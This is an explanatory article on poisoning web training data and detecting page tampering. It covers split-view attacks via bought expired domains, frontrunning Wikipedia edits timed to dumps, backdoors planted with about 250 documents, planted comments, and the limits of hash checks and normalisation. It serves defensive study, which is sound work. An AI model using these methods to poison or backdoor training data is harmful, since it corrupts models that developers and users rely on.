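# Detecting tampering with web pages before they are scraped for AI training

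## What counts as tampering with a web page that a training crawl will fetch?

Large language models learn mostly from text that programs called scrapers, or crawlers, download in bulk from the public web. The people who run a page can change it without notice before or after a scraper fetches it, and so can anyone who later gains control of its address. Tamper detection for training data means noticing such changes, usually by comparing the page a scraper receives with an earlier version. This matters because researchers have shown that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to change how a model behaves.

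### From web server to training set

Suppose a hospital publishes a page about a medicine. The body of the page holds a menu, an article and an area where readers leave comments. The article has a heading, a paragraph that reads "Adults may take 5 mg once a day", and a second paragraph. When a scraper requests the address, the hospital's server replies with HTML, the markup language of web pages, in which tags show where each part begins and ends. A browser, or a simpler program called a parser, turns this HTML into a nested structure of elements and text, the DOM tree (for Document Object Model). For the hospital page it looks like this:

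```
body
├── menu
├── article
│   ├── heading
│   ├── paragraph: "Adults may take 5 mg once a day"
│   └── second paragraph
└── comment area
```

Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and lets anyone download the results. It stores each server's full response in files that never change once written, and publishes a plain-text version alongside them. A stored collection of this kind is called a snapshot, but its pages aren't all fetched at once. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler gathered that month's 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August, so two pages in the same snapshot may have been fetched almost two weeks apart.

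The next step, text extraction, reduces the HTML to the plain text that a language model trains on. An extractor is meant to keep the article and drop the menu, and it may keep or drop the comments. The choice of extractor affects how well the model performs. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, models trained on the output of either of two dedicated extractors scored at least 2.5 points higher on the study's main benchmark than models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text.

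Filtering then removes most of the crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a process that started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. The developers removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty of the original documents.

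When several documents were nearly identical, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. This rule makes sense for pages that improve over time, but it also means that a late alteration may replace older, unaltered copies of the same page. If the hospital page had read "5 mg" in ten snapshots and "50 mg" in the eleventh, the eleventh would probably have counted as a near-duplicate and replaced the other ten. This isn't certain because the developers split the collection into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates only within each part.

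### Reference copies and hashes

To notice the altered dose, a checker has to compare the page with an earlier version. The reference copy is that earlier version, or its hash, and the fetch gap is the time between the earlier fetch and the later one being checked. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. An unchanged page always gives the same hash, but changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" gives an entirely different one. A dataset's maintainer can therefore publish a few dozen characters per page instead of the page itself, and anyone who fetches the page later can check it against them.

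Often there is no earlier copy or hash to check a page against. About 0.7 billion of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot, a third of the total, were new to its crawler, so its archives hold no earlier capture of those pages. Even dataset maintainers who had seen the original content rarely published hashes of it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among datasets distributed as lists of addresses for users to fetch themselves, very few came with hashes and none of the modern ones did.

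### Purpose and permission

A change to a page counts as tampering if the person making it intends to influence a model or has no right to change the page. The definition includes both conditions because each covers cases the other misses.

A test based only on permission would miss the attack that Carlini and colleagues studied most closely, in which an adversary buys lapsed domain names and can then "tamper" with the content at a small number of addresses. The buyer holds these addresses lawfully and may publish anything there. The change counts as tampering because of the buyer's purpose. In Carlini and colleagues' threat model, the altered data must differ enough from the intended data that a model trained on it gives poisoned results for some input the attacker chooses.

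A test of purpose alone fails in different cases. An intruder who breaks into the hospital's site to plant casino links is probably trying to influence search engines, not AI models. A scraper will still collect the links, and both the hospital and whoever builds the dataset would want to know about them.

The definition excludes honest mistakes. If an employee types "50 mg" instead of "5 mg", the text that reaches the training set is as wrong as if an attacker had written it, but this is not tampering because the employee is allowed to edit the page and is not trying to influence any model.

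That last case shows the limit of every method that works by comparison. The reference copy reads "5 mg" and the new fetch reads "50 mg". A typing error, a break-in and a deliberate attempt to mislead a model would all produce the same two versions, so nobody can tell from the comparison alone why the change was made or whether it was permitted. Somebody has to judge afterwards whether it was tampering, using other evidence such as the domain's registration record or a telephone call to the hospital.

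### Who can change the page

Four kinds of people can alter the hospital page, and they differ in how much of it they can reach.

A page's owner can change any part of it. Nearly all of the changes owners make are innocent, such as correcting errors, redesigning menus and updating advice. But an owner can tamper, for instance by rewriting a page about a product so that models will recommend the product. An outsider can also pressure an owner to do this. Carlini and colleagues mention this kind of coercion but leave it out of their experiments.

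A new owner of the domain can also change everything on the page. Domain names are registered for a limited term, and when a holder stops paying, anyone may take the name over. Long before training data was a target, attackers bought lapsed domains to serve malware or steal data, including domains of defunct banks and domains from which other websites still loaded program code. If the page is in a dataset distributed as a list of addresses, buying its domain allows split-view poisoning, in which later users of the list download something different from what its maintainers saw. A new owner doesn't need to keep any of the original content, so the hospital's menu, article and comments may all disappear.

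An intruder who gets in through a flaw in the site's software or with a stolen password may be able to change as much as the owner can, but has a reason to leave most of the page alone, because the hospital still runs the site and might notice. A typical edit would be to change one digit in one paragraph. Carlini and colleagues also set break-ins aside, remarking that they could only make their attacks more successful.

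Finally, a third party can use a feature that the site leaves open to the public. On the hospital page, the public can add to only the comment area. On Wikipedia, the public can edit most of the article, but volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average. An editor who knows when a snapshot will capture an article can alter it just beforehand, an attack called frontrunning poisoning. People who post in an open comment box broadly have the site's permission, so whether a comment counts as tampering usually depends on its purpose.

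The position of a change in the DOM tree therefore helps narrow down who made it. Any visitor could have added text to the comment area, but a new dose in the article points to the hospital, an intruder or a new owner. This reasoning assumes that the page itself changed. Someone who intercepts an unencrypted connection can alter what the scraper receives without changing the hospital's copy.

### How few documents it takes

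Tampering would matter little if it took millions of altered pages to change a model's behaviour. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data, sometimes to create a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

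Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. Each began like an ordinary document and continued with the trigger and a run of random text, to teach the model to respond to the trigger with gibberish. The researchers then had the models continue test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeably degraded output.

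The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended their training with a rise of more than 200. The largest models had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, also decided the outcome in two further sets of experiments. One planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and the other added the poison during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts an existing model.

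The result is solid but fairly narrow. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it directly after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model reads web text. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a backdoor from pretraining can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. However, in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, it fired on only 1.4% of prompts.

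The false dose on the hospital page also differs from a backdoor because it would have to outweigh all the other pages that give the right dose, whereas no honest text contradicts a rare trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of change, so their figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many it takes to change a fact.

Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, believes that attackers' main difficulty is getting pages they control into a training set at all. It considers the number of documents a lesser obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could always make that page longer.

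### How much of a comment reaches the model

Comment areas are a good place to test how hard it is for outsiders to get text into training data, since posting there requires no purchase or break-in. In July 2026, researchers published HalfLife, a method for estimating how much of the text that outsiders add to web pages would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they inserted test comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750 (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%).

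The researchers simulated the insertions and posted nothing on live websites. To confirm that a posted comment turns up in extracted text, they ran private copies of WordPress, the most common software among pages with comments. In a larger count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment features (23%) appeared to accept posts from people without an account. That figure may overstate how many are open to automated posting, because defences against it can run on the server and leave no trace in the HTML. The estimate also depends on Olmo 3's filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

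Filtering accounted for most of the removed comments, though not because the filters recognised planted text. They judge whole documents, so whether a comment is kept tends to depend on the page around it. A stranger's comment under the hospital's article would be more likely to be kept because of the article's quality. In the Olmo 3 pipeline as a whole, 3.8% of documents survived filtering and deduplication, which is not far from the 5.5% for the planted comments.

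An attacker would not choose pages at random, either. On pages that already have comments, the same figures imply that about 4% of insertions get through, so about 6,300 comments would put 250 into the training data. Combining this number with the finding of Souly and colleagues does not show that such an attack would work, because their poisoned documents were mostly gibberish and went into the training data without passing any filter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When the HalfLife researchers tried this, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. A false dose in a fluent sentence is much more like those claims than like gibberish.

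The researchers also planted this kind of fluent text in the training data of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The text favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the researchers measured how often each model preferred that rival. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of its training data, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples to follow instructions. The largest model's rates fell to 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model given the same tuning. The smallest model, at the highest dose of poison, kept 7.4 points of its original 18.6-point lead. The experiment used models that are small by current standards and covered only three pairs of rivals, so it is modest evidence that planted comments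 can shift a model's preferences before instruction tuning and that ordinary later training can undo much of the shift.

As one remedy, the HalfLife researchers propose that developers compare snapshots of the same page, as described above, and treat the page as riskier if new comments appeared between crawls. Comments are the easiest of the four sources of change to locate because they have their own branch of the DOM tree. Innocent changes are also most common there, because a comment area exists to collect new text from strangers.

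## How does the time between fetches let altered pages into a dataset?

An alteration gets into a dataset if it is on the page when the page is fetched, and the timing of that fetch depends on how the maintainers publish their data. Some publish a snapshot, so everyone who trains on it receives each page as it was when the maintainers' crawler visited. Others publish an index-based dataset, which lists addresses with a label or caption for each, and users fetch the content themselves. LAION-5B, for example, consisted of about five billion image addresses with captions. The images themselves would have filled several hundred terabytes, and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems.

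In Carlini and colleagues' notation, the maintainers collect a page or image at time t, a user of an index fetches it at a later time t′, and the attacker alters it at time t̂. The attacker makes the change between the two fetches in split-view poisoning (t < t̂ < t′) and just before the maintainers' fetch in frontrunning poisoning. If moderators need a time Δ to notice and undo a bad edit, the attacker has to act between t − Δ and t.

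```
split-view     t: maintainers see "5 mg"  →  t̂: page altered  →  t′: user downloads "50 mg"
frontrunning   t̂: page altered  →  t: snapshot saves "50 mg"  →  moderators restore "5 mg"
```

A split-view attack changes the page after the maintainers fetch it at time t, so a hash they took at t would expose the change to anyone who checks the page later. A frontrunning attack changes the page before t, so the maintainers' own copy contains the altered text and matches the hash. If moderators have since restored the live page, it would not match and would look like the tampered version.

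### Buying a lapsed domain

A split-view attacker can't know when people will download the content, so they need to control an address for months or years. They can get that control by buying a lapsed domain. To find out how many were available, Carlini and colleagues examined ten index-based datasets of images. Three were older collections of celebrity faces, and the other seven paired images with captions. The researchers looked up every domain name in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and called a domain expired only if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist.

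Expired domain names are not always for sale, so the researchers counted a domain as buyable only if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, was offering it in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them, because buying from squatters tends to be slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by how many of the dataset's images each hosted per dollar of its price.

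At the top of that ranking, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 70,000 in COYO-700M. A larger budget was enough to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues gave that budget as $10,000 in an earlier version of the paper and as $1,000 in the 2024 version. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

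New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and the researchers checked it the same day. About 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000, and 0.15% were on domains that cost less than $10,000. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and some of the domains they visited early on had lapsed before they published the list. Even someone who downloaded COYO-700M within an hour of its release would therefore have fetched the earliest entries almost a year after the maintainers did.

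Buying a domain harms only the people who download the dataset afterwards, and by 2022 the oldest of these datasets had been out for more than ten years. To see whether anyone still downloaded them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three at random, and recorded requests for six months. About 15 million requests arrived per month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, from all six domains, and at least half of its requests were for images in that dataset. For one dataset of about three million images, 64 of the 2,401 addresses that visited each month passed this test.

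Across the ten datasets, more than 800 downloads passed the test. The true number is probably higher, because the test misses people who spread a download over several internet addresses or fetched only part of a dataset, as was usual with the largest ones. Some visitors finished within hours and others took weeks, so two users who began on the same day could have received different versions of the same image. In this study, the researchers answered every image request with an error message. They also looked for evidence that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

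### From bought domains to a changed model

The new owner of a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are already in the published index. This makes the attack harder than in earlier poisoning experiments, where the attacker controlled both. To test whether it would still work, Carlini and colleagues simulated it on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on that copy to match images with text.

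For the label "apple", the researchers found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were on domains that could be bought, and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. A model trained on this data might learn that the picture shows an apple. The researchers did this for ten labels, choosing domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total, and the trained model gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases.

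A second version targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter relies on the same kind of image-and-text model and blocks pictures it judges sexually explicit. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers replaced 1,000 images that the dataset's index marked as unsafe with copies of that picture. The filter then wrongly blocked at least 90% of the harmless pictures.

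The 1,000 images used for each target are 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of what $60 could buy. An attacker with a particular target would pay more per useful image than that comparison suggests, because the $60 buys the cheapest images, whatever their captions. The success rates come from only ten targets of each kind, all planted in one training run. The experiment does show that controlling images alone can be enough to make a model misjudge a picture the attacker chooses. It did not test whether bought web pages would change what a language model writes.

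### Index-based datasets since 2022

All of these prices and counts date from 2022, and the datasets have changed since. LAION-5B's maintainers withdrew it after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in it, and in 2024 they released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), they removed 2,236 links and kept about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. The cleaning was meant to remove illegal material and did not include a check for domains that had changed owners.

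Many of the addresses have also stopped working. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) needed 10,000 working examples from LAION and had to check that each address still responded, because a large portion of the images had gone offline. An address can stop working because its domain lapsed or because someone deleted the file from a site that is still running, so this doesn't show how many images an attacker could now control by buying domains. Exposure rose with age in the 2022 data, so it has probably grown for any of these datasets whose users do not check hashes.

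Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent figure covers the domain trade in general. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox found buyers took over about 65,000 expired domains a day between January and June 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. Infoblox sells protection against malicious domains, and the buyers it describes want the old sites' visitors and search rankings. The count shows that buying expired domains is routine, but it doesn't measure how many of them appear in training datasets. Strong demand could even make the attack more expensive by leaving fewer cheap domains to buy.

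### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

A frontrunning attacker doesn't need to own a website, because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead offers regular snapshots, known as dumps, for people who want the text in bulk. A false statement captured in a dump stays there even after volunteers remove it from the article. It can also spread to other resources, such as DBpedia, a database of facts that researchers use to build question-answering systems. DBpedia takes its content from Wikipedia's dumps and may go months without an update.

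In 2022 an outsider could estimate when a dump would reach a given article. Dumps of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each processed its share of the articles in numerical order. Their pace hardly changed from one dump to the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the progress of each dump as it ran. From this, Carlini and colleagues could predict most capture times to within about 30 minutes.

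The researchers also needed to know how long a bad edit lasts. To avoid vandalising articles themselves, they searched 18 months of past edits for the phrases that editors typically use when they undo something. Half of the reversions came within about five minutes of the bad edit, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

An attacker who edits an article too late misses the dump, but an edit made too early may be reverted before the dump captures it. For each article, the researchers worked out the earliest and latest times at which the dump could have captured it. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made by the earliest time and survived until the latest. On these cautious assumptions, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

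Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach that share. Their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on vandals' internet addresses, and it uses the best timing as judged in hindsight. But it also includes only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could repeat an edit each time a volunteer removed it.

The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that a single edit gets into a dump, about one in fifteen. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough. Getting that many altered articles into one dump would take about 3,850 edits, and the limits and bans would stop an attempt on that scale. But someone who wanted to change the dose in a single article about a medicine would need only a few tries.

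The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found Wikipedia easier to poison in 22 of them than in English. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing more predictable. The same caveats about bans and limits apply. The lowest figures may also be too low, because the researchers could only roughly estimate capture times in languages with few edits. Training sets for many languages often rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, so an altered article is likely to make up a larger share of a model's training data in that language.

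### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, both of which force an attacker to keep an alteration in place for longer than moderators need to find it. One is to capture Wikipedia articles in random order. The attacker then can't tell when the dump will reach an article, and has to keep the edit in place for the whole run to be sure it is captured. The researchers estimate that edits take 2.5 hours to review on average. If a dump takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 2.5/24 chance of being captured, so about 89.5% of articles would be protected. The English dump already took nearly a day, so only the order would have to change.

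This calculation treats every edit as lasting the average time, and that average is probably longer, judging by the researchers' own data. If 10% of bad edits survive for more than a day, a randomly ordered dump is certain to include those made at its start. Another 22% last between an hour and a day. If all of these disappeared soon after the first hour, the overall chance of capture would be about 11%. If most of them lasted nearly a day, it would be close to a third. The protected share is therefore between two thirds and 89%.

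For comparison, an attacker who can time an edit to within an hour of the dump, as was possible in 2022, would succeed about 32% of the time, going by the share of edits that last more than an hour. Random order probably improves on that, though by less than the figure of 89.5% suggests. (The estimate of 6.5% can't serve as the starting point for this comparison because it is a deliberately low bound.)

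The other defence is to copy the articles, wait before releasing the copy, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Accepting corrections only from trusted moderators prevents an attacker from using the waiting period to delete good text. According to Carlini and colleagues' figures, giving moderators a day instead of five minutes to review edits would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%.

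Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted. They leave out edits that nobody noticed, so the share of malicious edits caught within a day must be lower than 90%, by an unknown amount. Attackers can also choose edits that are less likely to be caught. Carlini and colleagues point to articles with few active editors, languages with few moderators, and small changes that look valid to a human reader. If a dose in an article on a rarely used medicine goes from 5 mg to 50 mg and no volunteer checks it, neither a random order nor a day's delay will keep the false figure out of the dataset.

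### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

Before publication, the researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness and their proposed defences, and Wikimedia acknowledged the problem. In January 2026, it decided to release a new kind of export alongside the old one and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The run due on 20 January did not start. Attackers now have fewer dumps to target, but an altered article stays in the newest dump for longer.

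The Wikimedia Foundation generates the new exports from a table in its central data store that holds every revision of every page on all its wikis, according to its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. A program that reads from this table doesn't need to visit live articles one after another, so the timing pattern of 2022 probably doesn't apply to these exports. They may still have a cut-off, however, and a single cut-off for all articles would be easier to target than a separate one for each.

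The table can also differ from Wikipedia. Wikimedia Foundation engineers found missing revisions and mismatched metadata in an early version, and designed a step to reconcile the table with Wikipedia. If a missing revision had undone vandalism, the export would keep the vandalised text.

With a complete history, people who build training sets could take the newest version of each article that had stood unchanged for, say, a week, instead of the newest version overall. This would give them much of the benefit of a delayed dump without any action by Wikimedia, but it would not remove alterations that nobody had noticed.

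The old system is still in place. Wikimedia has no plan to remove its file of current articles and templates from it, and the 2022 findings may still hold for that file. The foundation gives stability and reliable delivery as its reasons for the new exports. It does not mention poisoning, so it is unclear whether it has adopted either defence. Its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, also offers a machine learning dataset of English and French articles, last updated in May 2026. The 2022 estimates don't cover that dataset.

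### Common Crawl has no moderators

Wikipedia is a small part of most language models' training data. Developers take far more text from Common Crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) points out that they usually use filtered versions such as C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on Common Crawl in an appendix but did not carry it out. The attacker buys an expired domain that earlier snapshots included and waits for the crawler to come back. As in split-view poisoning, a new owner has replaced the content of a known address, but the altered page ends up in the snapshot itself, as in frontrunning poisoning, so everyone who uses that snapshot gets it.

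Someone who buys a domain to get altered pages into Common Crawl doesn't need precise timing, because Common Crawl has no volunteers who revert bad edits. The buyer only has to keep the domain, and can add links that lead the crawler to more pages. A random crawling order or a day's delay would make no difference to someone who controls a site for a year.

The crawler may not return often, though. It seems to give lower priority to domains that fail to respond in several crawls in a row. More than 90% of its recorded visits to the domains that Carlini and colleagues had bought went to a single domain, and some others received little traffic over three years. The researchers may have partly caused this, since their servers answered with error messages.

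Outsiders who don't own a domain can get text into the same snapshots in other ways, such as through the comment areas examined in the HalfLife study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The study also concluded that adverts placed through automated systems are not a practical way to get text into training data.

Common Crawl is too large for anyone to poison much of it, but filtering can greatly increase the share of any poisoned text that gets through. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, one megabyte of added text is about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl snapshot. If all of it passed the filters of CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, it would be about 12 millionths of the English text, or 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

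## What does a single hash of a page detect?

A hash detects any change, however small, in the data it covers. Carlini and colleagues propose it as a defence against split-view poisoning. The check has three steps:

1. When the maintainer first collects an item x, they compute h = H(x), where H is a cryptographic hash function, and publish h in the index next to the item's address.
2. When a user later fetches that address and receives x′, the user's download program computes H(x′).
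3. The program keeps x′ if H(x′) = h and discards it if not.

The researchers recommend SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, so the hashes for all the images in LAION-5B would take up only about 160 gigabytes. Publishing them also avoids the copyright problem, because nobody can turn a hash back into an image.

Comparing the hashes gives either a match or a mismatch. The user gets a mismatch whether the hospital changes one digit or replaces the whole page, and can't tell from it where the change is or how large it is.

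### Accidents and attackers

Libraries and archives have long used similar checks to detect damaged files. NDSA's *2017 Fixity Survey Report* describes two popular kinds: simple checksums, such as cyclic redundancy checks, and cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and the SHA family. Any of them will almost certainly detect damage from a failing disk. Tampering is harder to detect because the attacker chooses the altered data, and can easily add a few bytes that restore a simple checksum's original value. A hash function needs two properties to withstand this.

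One property of a cryptographic hash is second-preimage resistance, which means that given x, nobody can feasibly find a different x′ with H(x′) = H(x). This stops someone who buys the hospital's lapsed domain from changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" undetected, because the index already contains the original page's hash and the altered page would need to have the same hash.

The other property is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A function can have the first property without this one, because here the attacker can choose both inputs. Collision resistance matters when the attacker controls the page before the maintainer first fetches it. A dishonest owner could prepare a harmless version and a false version with the same hash, show the maintainer the harmless one, and switch later. HTML makes this easier because a page can contain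 filler that no reader sees.

MD5 no longer has collision resistance. Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now find one in seconds. Finding a second preimage is still impractical, so an MD5 hash would probably detect tampering by the buyer of a lapsed domain but not by the dishonest owner. The same is true of SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. Nobody has found a collision for SHA-256, and a brute-force search would take about 2^128 attempts.

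### Four ways to hash the hospital page

For an image, x is the file, but for a web page the maintainer has to decide which form of the page to hash. Suppose the hospital's menu contains the line "Page served at 14:02", and the time changes with every request. The four options below differ in how they handle this harmless change and the change from "5 mg" to "50 mg".

A hash of the raw bytes covers the HTML exactly as the server sent it. If the page shows the current time and a dose, a change to either causes a mismatch. Because the time changes at every request, the page never matches its reference hash again, so the check can't show whether an attacker has changed the dose.

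**Rendered DOM tree.** A browser loads the page and runs its scripts, and the checker writes out the resulting tree as text and hashes that. Both changes again cause a mismatch. Some trivial differences disappear, such as extra spaces inside a tag, but the tree also includes whatever the scripts add. If a script fetched the dose from a separate file, the raw HTML would stay the same when the dose changed, and only the rendered tree would differ. (A scraper that doesn't run scripts would never collect that dose in the first place.)

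A checker can normalise a page's HTML before hashing it, by removing or standardising the parts whose changes don't matter. Suppose a page shows the current time in its menu and a dose in its main text. If the checker deletes the menu, the hash stays the same when only the time changes, but differs when the dose changes. If the checker instead replaces every number with a placeholder, the hash stays the same in both cases and the check misses a false dose.

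**Extracted text.** The hash covers only the plain text that an extractor produces, so the outcome depends on the extractor. Trafilatura, which tries to isolate a page's main content, would probably drop the menu, so the new dose would cause a mismatch but the new time would not. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes WARChain, a research project that hashes text taken from the HTML with Beautiful Soup. This general parsing library normally returns the menu's text as well, so the new time would also cause a mismatch. The maintainer and the user also need the same version of the extractor, because two versions may produce different text from identical HTML.

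### What normalisation hides

Every normalisation rule prevents some false alarms, but an attacker can make use of the same rule:

| Rule | Harmless changes it hides | Tampering it can also hide |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse spaces and line breaks | Reformatted HTML | New indentation in a code sample, which can alter what a Python program does |
| Delete the menu | Timestamps, links to new sections | Text or links planted in the menu |
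| Delete the comment area | New comments from readers | Planted comments |
| Delete scripts | New advertising code | A script that changes the dose in the reader's browser |
| Delete the attributes of tags | New style names, session codes | A link that now leads to another site |
| Replace numbers with a placeholder | Dates, visitor counts | "5 mg" changed to "50 mg" |

A rule that removes part of a page before hashing does no harm if that part never reaches the training data. Deleting the menu is safe when the developer's text extraction also drops menus. Deleting comments is riskier, since most of the test comments in the HalfLife study survived extraction. Anyone who knows the rules also knows which parts of the page are unchecked.

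For a text dataset, it is usually best to hash the extracted text, using the same extractor that prepares the training data. Anything the hash leaves out is then also missing from that data. This is easy for a developer who controls the whole process, but harder for someone who publishes an index, because they don't know which extractor each user will choose. Hashing extracted text also doesn't suit datasets that pair images with text, since their captions often come from an attribute of the image's tag, which text extraction usually discards.

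### How much harmless data the check discards

Carlini and colleagues tested strict hash matching on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images. They compared the original files from 2018 with files downloaded from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Enforcing the hashes would have kept a third of the dataset and discarded 1.8 million images that still loaded. Recompressing an image, resizing it or uploading a sharper copy is enough to cause a mismatch.

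Very few of these mismatches look like attacks. The researchers searched the same dataset for domains that hosted more than ten images, whose images had changed and whose registration date was new. Using exact hashes, they found three. One belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advert. The other two still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their images. The search would have missed break-ins and dishonest owners, because neither involves a new registration.

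The researchers estimate that an attacker could buy control of at least 0.08% of Conceptual Captions, or about 2,600 images, for $1,000. The check would keep those images out, but it would also discard 1.8 million others, nearly 700 for each one the attacker could replace. A developer with data to spare may still find this worthwhile, because 1,000 replaced images were enough to mislead a model trained on the much larger LAION-400M.

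These figures are for images. An image file normally stays the same until somebody replaces it, but many servers generate a new copy of a page for each visitor. The raw bytes of web pages would therefore probably match less often than images do, although their extracted text might match more often.

A small measurement of web pages gives some support to the second guess. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) studied how often AI search services change the sources they cite. To check whether the cited pages were changing too, Sielinski downloaded them each day from 3 to 11 February 2026, extracted their text with Trafilatura and hashed it with SHA-256. For most of the top-cited websites, the text stayed the same from day to day. A few had changed at every check, including, among Perplexity's sources, the site of the magazine *Runner's World*.

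A website counted as changed if any of its cited pages had a new hash, so the results overstate how often a single page changes. Sielinski suggests that timestamps, session codes and advertising slots caused the daily changes. The hash covered only extracted text, so the extractor must have failed to remove any such material. The study did not check whether some of these changes were real edits.

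Sielinski's paper, a preprint from the company IQRush, gives no overall percentage. It covers nine days and three consumer topics, and leaves out pages whose servers blocked the scraper. It suggests that hashes of extracted text are stable enough to be useful when fetches are a day apart. The gap in the Conceptual Captions test was five years, which would allow far more ordinary editing.

### Archived pages that change their hash

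An archived page should be the easiest case because its owner can no longer edit it, although the archive still could. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) demonstrated this with an archive they set up for the purpose. Its copy of a NASA page showed atmospheric carbon dioxide at 406.31 parts per million in August 2017 and at 270.31 in October. A reader could catch this kind of change by hashing the page on each visit, but only if an unaltered copy always produces the same hash.

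Aturban and colleagues selected 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives, including the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress. The archives had captured the pages between 1996 and 2017. The researchers downloaded each one 39 times over 422 days, from November 2017 to January 2019, using a browser that ran the pages' scripts.

The hash covered the HTML and every other file the browser loaded to display the page, such as images, style sheets and scripts. Half of the pages had 32 or more of these files. The hash also covered the files' addresses, the servers' status codes and the response headers that should stay constant. To avoid false alarms, the researchers requested unmodified files where the archive offered them, and left out the archives' own banners and anything loaded from the live web.

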